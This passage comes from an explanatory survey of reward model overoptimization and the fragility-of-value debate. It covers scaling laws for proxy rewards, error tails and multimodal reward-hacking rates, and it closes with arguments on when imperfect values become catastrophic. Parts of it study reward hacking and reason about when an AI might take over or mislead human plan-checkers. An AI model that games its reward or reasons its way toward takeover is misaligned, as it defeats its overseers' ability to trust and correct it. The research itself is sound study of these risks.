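The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β), then returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

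Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the best-of-N formula, halving β alone doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements in place of true utility.

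Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and proposed such a formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to represent true utility, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward grew roughly as √(log M).

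They explain this with a simple model in which true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M responses is on average at most σ · √(2 log(2M)) above the mean. If gains were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise them by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M in place of √(log M) fitted almost as well. The results are consistent with light-tailed true rewards, but they don't measure the tail of the error.

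### Why the reward falls if the tails are light

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, harder optimization shouldn't lower true utility. Yet Gao and colleagues observed that true utility fell, and the errors in the tail tests were mostly light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true utility. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length without limit. Optimization then produces overlong answers that score higher but are worse.

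In their interpretation, noise reduces α and unfamiliar outputs cause the loss that β measures. Developers can reduce the loss from unfamiliar outputs, but not the loss from noise, by collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model as the policy changes. If α and β stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that k rounds of retraining add β·d·log k to the final true score.

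Yano and colleagues provide more recent evidence that errors depend on true value. They used six highly ranked reward models to score existing language model responses to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 model-problem pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the spread of scores among wrong answers is the spread of their errors. The errors therefore often varied most where true value was lowest, the pattern that can make best-of-N fail even when errors are normally distributed.

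Kwa and colleagues offer two other possible explanations. OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lacked, or a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too. Nobody has ruled out either. But Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve eventually falls below its starting point, which independent errors can't cause, however heavy their tails. If the curve is accurate that far out, dependence must be at least part of the explanation.

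### Similar accuracy, different losses

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. If true utility V and error X were independent and normal, accuracy would be enough to predict the effect of optimization. It would equal 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between V and the proxy score U. At an accuracy of 75%, V and X would have equal variances, so half of any gain in U would be a gain in V.

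Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimizing it. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, each with a different share of the training labels reversed. Each model in turn served as the true utility, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the share of the possible true gain that optimizing the proxy achieved.

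The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy could lead to very different losses, because accuracy gives every pair equal weight while an optimizer concentrates on part of the ranking. For reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs contrasted a highly ranked response with a middling one. For best-of-N, pairs of middling and poor responses were more informative. Wen and colleagues suggest that the two methods differed because reinforcement learning optimized the policy more aggressively. Comparing more responses per prompt also improved the predictions. Gui and colleagues' audit of top-scored responses similarly focuses on part of the ranking.

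### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

The effect of an error also depends on how training uses the scores. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. A model computes a number called a logit for each output and converts these into probabilities. In the simplest version of their analysis, training changes an output's logit at a rate of

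(probability of the output) × (its score − the current average score).

An error in an output's score is usually harmless if the output still scores below the initial average, because training makes that output less likely anyway. The exception is an error that puts the best output below that average.

An error on a very unlikely output also has little effect, because the first factor is tiny. Shang and colleagues proved this for scores between −1 and 1, so the theorem does not cover rare outputs with enormous scores. For the effect to stay small, the output's initial probability must be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts.

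An error can even help by keeping training away from a mediocre output. Suppose the best output is worth 1, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and every other output is worth −1. The mediocre output starts with a probability of 5% and the best one with 0.05%. The average score is then about −0.91, so the mediocre output's logit initially rises about 90 times as fast as the best one's. Training shifts most of the probability to the mediocre output and then almost stops, because that output's score is now nearly equal to the average and every other output is very unlikely.

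If the proxy scores the mediocre output at −1 instead, training moves directly toward the best one. The time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. This proxy's uniform error is 1.8, almost the full range of true utility, so the 2ε bound cannot show that the proxy is useful.

The reverse mistake, scoring a bad output too high, is harmful. A bad output that scores higher than the best one leads to reward hacking. Even a moderately high score can delay training if the bad output is common at the start.

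Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust the accuracy measure so that a wrong ranking doesn't count as a mistake if all the worse answers scored below the policy's average. In tests with four language models and 13 reward models, the adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The correlation was stronger in Wen and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because those reward models differed mainly in their label noise.

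### Automatic checks and current reward models

Developers also train models with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. If the check returns 1 or 0 and the output's true value is also 1 or 0, the error can only be −1, 0 or 1, so it can't be heavy-tailed. The main concerns are how often bad outputs pass the check and whether training makes such outputs more common.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models exploit flawed rewards when deciding whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward checked only the form of the response and favored refusals. A larger model judged that 43% of outputs from a 2-billion-parameter model exploited this reward, compared with 18% from a 32-billion-parameter model. When the reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer, these rates fell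 to 26% and 12%.

In several settings, exploitation was more common among outputs whose reward had risen during training than among all outputs. The higher scores therefore came partly from exploitation, which again suggests that error depends on true value.

Partial credit can also misdirect training. Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once, giving it either half a point for each instruction it followed or one point only if it followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model trained with half points sometimes learned only that one. Rewarding only full success could teach both, although in other cases only partial credit worked.

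As of December 2026, there appears to be no published measurement of error tails for the reward models that leading developers use, or for rewards in agentic tasks, where a model acts over many steps. Yano and colleagues' data come closest to such a measurement for newer open models, because the errors on wrong answers can be read directly from their scores. But they tested which distributions fit the scores for only one combination of problem set and language model. The class of distributions they considered includes both light-tailed and heavy-tailed ones, so a good fit doesn't show which kind of tail these errors have.

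## Which kind of closeness the fragility-of-value argument needs

In the 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". His main examples are minds that share nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever, across the whole universe. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery but not discoveries themselves might produce only the feeling. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

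People often repeat a stronger claim, that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong values would produce a future of almost no worth. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Winter Cross's informal account of the research behind *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, starts from this claim. Yudkowsky's original sentence also covers goals that have nothing to do with human ones, and no notion of closeness is needed for those. As the AI researcher Alex Turner explains it, a decent future takes resources, and most goals are best served by using those resources for something else. But the claim about slightly wrong values depends on what "slightly" means.

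Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, doubted in 2019 that even a tiny distance from true human values would be fatal. Yudkowsky's examples leave out a value entirely, a mistake people make when they write descriptions by hand. Someone describing a face might forget the nostrils, but a model trained on photographs is unlikely to. Grace guessed that learned values would be imperfect but much closer to human ones. The usual scenario also assumes that an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct them fast enough.

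A weakness of the comparison with faces is that an image generator draws samples that resemble its training data rather than searching for the image with the highest score. A commenter on Grace's post suggested a closer test, finding the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like and checking whether it looks like a cat. Researchers who optimized images to excite particular neurons in a network got noise and meaningless patterns. Learning from examples may therefore prevent the missing nostrils but still leave worthless options with very high scores.

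### Distance, dynamics and curvature

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied to Grace that "distance" is undefined until someone chooses a metric. Two descriptions of value may be close in terms of human concepts but far apart in an AI's internal representation, or the reverse. Value might not be fragile if we measure distance in human concepts, but nobody knows how to write that metric down. Wentworth said that value is fragile under many mathematically simple metrics.

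In a later comment on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Wentworth used the 2ε bound to argue that large losses are problems of generalization, not approximation. In such cases, the proxy fits well in one region but isn't even approximately right outside it.

Turner, in a review of Grace's post, described fragility as a measure of how sensitive the value of the outcome is to changes in the goals of the agents that shape it. This sensitivity depends on which changes we consider and on how the agents' goals affect the world. A maximizer and a quantilizer can produce very different futures from the same flawed utility function. Two people may therefore agree on a metric and still disagree about fragility, because one expects a sudden takeover by a maximizer and the other expects many systems that constrain one another.

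Wentworth answered that we can separate the dynamics from the utility function by defining utility over states of the world and letting each scenario determine which states are reachable. We can then ask which changes to the utility function still make the new function's best reachable state nearly optimal under the original. This works for exact maximization but not fully for a quantilizer, whose choice also depends on how likely each option was before optimization.

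Wentworth also sketched a toy model. Near the best state, true utility is approximately

V ≈ V* − ½ · (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …),

where V* is its maximum, dᵢ is the distance moved in direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. With curvatures of 100 and 0.01, moving one unit loses 50 in one direction and 0.005 in the other. If the optimizer can move only in the flat direction, every state it can reach nearby is almost as good as the best.

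However, the same error shifts the optimum less in a steep direction. Suppose the proxy adds 0.1 · d to true utility in a direction with curvature λ. Its maximum then shifts by 0.1/λ, and the loss is 0.1²/(2λ). This is 0.00005 for a curvature of 100 and 0.5 for a curvature of 0.01, so the same error causes ten thousand times as much loss in the flat direction. We therefore can't tell from curvature alone whether value is fragile. The model also describes only states close to the best one, while the fragility argument is mostly about optimizers that end up far away. Wentworth said that the model has "a very long list of problems".

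### Five meanings of "slightly wrong"

| Meaning | Can nearly all value be lost? | Optimization needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small error on every option | Not if the error is small compared with what is at stake | No amount is enough |
| Small error on familiar options | Yes | Enough to reach unfamiliar options that the proxy overrates |
| High correlation on familiar options | Yes | Enough to make rare, overrated options common |
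| Short edit to a description | Depends on the edit | Any amount, for a flipped sign |
| One value missing | Yes, if the rest is worthless without it | Enough to start trading the missing value away |

Suppose closeness means that the error is small for every future, and let an empty future be worth 0 and the best future 1. If no future is worse than the empty one, losing 90% of the possible value requires an error of at least 0.45 for some future, which is large on this scale. But if the worst possible future is worth −100, an error of half a percent of the range from worst to best could lose all the value between the best future and an empty one.

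**Small error on familiar options.** Cross and colleagues studied proxies that have passed a test limiting how often they disagree with true utility. In their example, an AI controls two railway switches. Leaving both trains on the straight track is worth 0.9, turning only one is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and turning both causes a crash worth 0. A proxy that scores the crash at 1 and everything else correctly is wrong about one setting in four. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so a proxy with an error rate below one in a million could still rank a crash above every other setting.

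The test works better if many states are perfect, meaning they have the highest value on the scale. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, a proxy must be wrong about at least 101 states before every sufficiently strong optimizer is certain to end up in the worst state. But a single mistake can make the worst state tie with the perfect ones, so some optimizers might choose it.

When states vary continuously, Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic proxy always exists, however strict the limit on disagreement. Their proof starts from the true utility function and adds a thin spike at its worst point. If the spike is a tenth as wide as the space in each of 100 dimensions, it takes up 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the space. Random sampling would never find it, and no slope outside the spike would guide a hill-climbing search to it. The proof therefore matters most for an optimizer that can find the exact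 maximum by some other means.

**High correlation.** Suppose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the proxy matches them exactly, except that one option in a million is worthless but scores 1.01. Their correlation is above 0.99999, but an exact maximizer picks a worthless option. The highest-scoring of 1,000 randomly drawn options is one of these only 0.1% of the time, but with 10 million draws it almost always is.

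*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes the claim that every misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimization, which may differ from goal to goal, from the claim that a single amount is dangerous for all of them. Rare errors like these can make every proxy in a family fail eventually without making any single N dangerous for the whole family, because for any N, another proxy's worthless options can be rarer still.

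These constructions show that a bad proxy can pass a test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Carlsmith reconstructs the usual argument that it is, which relies on the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. According to this argument, strong optimization breaks the correlation between the proxy and true utility, so the option with the highest proxy score has the same expected true value as a random option. This assumes that the proxy loses all connection with true utility. A proxy that generalizes even partly could do much better.

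Cross and colleagues say that estimating the probability of catastrophe would require a prior over the proxies that training might produce. One candidate gives more weight to functions with shorter programs, since there is some evidence that machine learning tends to produce simple functions. But program length depends on the programming language, and we can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as we like by choosing the language.

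Measuring closeness by the length of an edit has the same problem. Yudkowsky suggested that if an exact specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, mutating it would quickly destroy the value of the result. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the extreme case, in which putting a minus sign in front of the whole function changes about one bit and makes the worst outcome the optimum. It also notes that small changes usually have small effects, for instance when an edit slightly changes the parameters of a smooth, convex function that represents the values.

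A flipped sign does harm under even the weakest optimization, but it also reverses the ranking of familiar options, so almost any test would reveal it. Errors in the relative weights of different values are harder to notice. In the earlier example with happiness x and beauty y, true utility is x + y and its maximum is 6.64. Maximizing the proxy 1.1x + y loses 0.003, and maximizing 2x + y loses 0.17. With 19x + y, beauty falls to zero and the loss is 2.40, the same as if the proxy had left beauty out. In a written formula, changing a weight from 1 to 2 or from 1 to 19 is an edit of a character or two.

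Cross and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever the set of feasible states is bounded. For any state in which no feature can rise without another falling, some proxy that increases with every feature has that state as its only optimum. For example, a restaurant AI whose proxy rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still sacrifice satisfaction completely. Optimizing such a proxy doesn't waste resources, though, so it leads to the worst state only if the set of feasible states has an unusual shape.

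When a proxy omits a feature that matters, optimization tends to push that feature to its minimum, but the loss depends on how true utility combines the features. Suppose three features share nine units of resources and the proxy ignores one of them, so the optimizer splits all nine units equally between the other two. This loses 18% of the possible value if true utility is the sum of the features' square roots, and all of it if true utility is their product.

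Yudkowsky's examples are closer to the product, since a universe full of discoveries may be worthless if nobody is conscious. Even with a product, a proxy that gives the third feature half the correct exponent loses only 14% of the value. Grace's distinction between leaving a value out and learning it imperfectly therefore matters a great deal, provided the learned weights aren't too far off.

### Values that leave room for others

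Carlsmith's 2024 essay examines when a future optimized for one set of values would be poor according to a slightly different set. Some values are easy to satisfy. An AI that wants at least one paperclip could get it and leave the rest of the universe alone, unlike an AI that wants as many as possible. But Carlsmith notes that if an AI has several goals, the most resource-hungry one will eventually determine how it uses most of its resources.

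An AI might also care somewhat about how well things go by people's values. Suppose its own goal is linear in resources, and it gives human value 1% as much weight. If human value is also linear, the AI maximizes its utility by giving people nothing. Now suppose human value has sharply diminishing returns, so that a millionth of the resources provides 63% of the possible value, and each further millionth provides 63% of what remains. The AI would then give people about nine millionths of the resources, which would provide 99.99% of the possible value.

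However we rescale that AI's utility function, its uniform error is at least half the range of human value, so the 2ε bound guarantees nothing. Small uniform error is sufficient for a good outcome but not necessary.

Carlsmith also asks how extreme the optimization has to be. Mild optimization for paperclips already produces very little that people value, but the goal of making paperclips is very different from human values. For an AI with slightly distorted ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, it is less clear how much optimization would make its behavior diverge radically from what people wanted. Carlsmith thinks optimization must be extreme to some degree to break the correlation, but he regards how extreme as an open question.

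Turner has objected that people's values don't seem to fail this way. Someone's wish to help a brother is never a perfect copy of what the brother wants. If optimization always magnified such errors, becoming wiser and living longer would lead that person to create a future the brother deeply regretted, which Turner finds implausible. Turner argues that values also influence which plans an agent considers, and someone who cares about a brother has no reason to search for plans that exploit flaws in that care. Whether this applies to an AI depends on whether it acts on values of this kind or searches for whatever plan scores highest.

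Fragility also bears less on whether an AI would seize power than on what would happen afterwards. Carlsmith points out that if taking over were easy enough, an AI might do it even if a human-run future gave it 99% of what it wanted. If takeover were risky, the fragility of the AI's own values could matter, because an AI that expected a human-run future to be nearly worthless by its own standards would have more reason to take the risk.

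### Can a proxy be close on unfamiliar options?

Given Wentworth's point about generalization, the dispute is now about whether anyone can obtain a proxy that stays close to true utility on unfamiliar options. Cross accepts that a small enough limit on the largest error rules out the most severe catastrophes, but argues that guaranteeing such a limit is infeasible. A change in a tiny region can greatly increase the largest error, and no ordinary test covers every region.

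*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that a complete utility function for the real world is impossible to specify, because interacting variables produce more outcomes than any physical computer could evaluate. This rules out listing outcomes and valuing them one by one, but a general rule could still assign a value to every outcome. For example, a rule that values futures by their number of paperclips covers every possible future, even though nobody could list them all. The difficulty is finding a rule that extends human values correctly.

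A good choice also doesn't require uniform closeness, because only the errors on the best option and the chosen one matter. If the optimizer proposes a plan before carrying it out, people can examine that plan instead of every possible one. But checking that the proxy doesn't overrate the plan requires judging the plan's true value, which is close to the original problem. The check is useful only if people's judgment of the plan is more reliable than the proxy's score, and a manipulative plan could mislead people too.

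An approximate utility function may have no definite true utility to be close to. Wentworth notes that it is unclear, even by a person's own standards, what their values would mean in situations far from familiar ones. Another commenter on Grace's post worried less about fragility than about people not knowing their own values, especially in situations nobody has faced. In such cases, the error has no definite size until people decide how to extend their values.

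Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic than Wentworth about learned concepts. They agreed that vision models trained on rich enough data would learn roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth didn't expect the same for values, which depend partly on hypothetical situations that never occur and which people disagree about far more than they do about trees. Shah thought things were reasonably likely to go badly if developers froze an AI's learned idea of human values and then made the AI much more capable, but he expected the AI to keep learning instead.

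They also disagreed about what kind of evidence was relevant. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted a way to verify it. Wentworth compared the problem to building the world's largest bridge, where an engineer wouldn't rely on the record of smaller bridges without simulating the new design.

The most relevant evidence would be how accurate learned proxies are on the options they rate highest, because accuracy on typical options doesn't settle the question. Gao and colleagues' experiments are discouraging because true scores fell under hard optimization, although they fell less with larger proxies. If that trend continued on options unlike the training data, it would support Grace's view.

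Researchers can also test proxies against one another without knowing the true utility. They could train several on different data, put their scores on a common scale, optimize against each, and score the results with the others. If two proxies differ by 0.6 on some option, at least one is wrong by 0.3 or more. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because proxies trained on similar human judgements may share mistakes.
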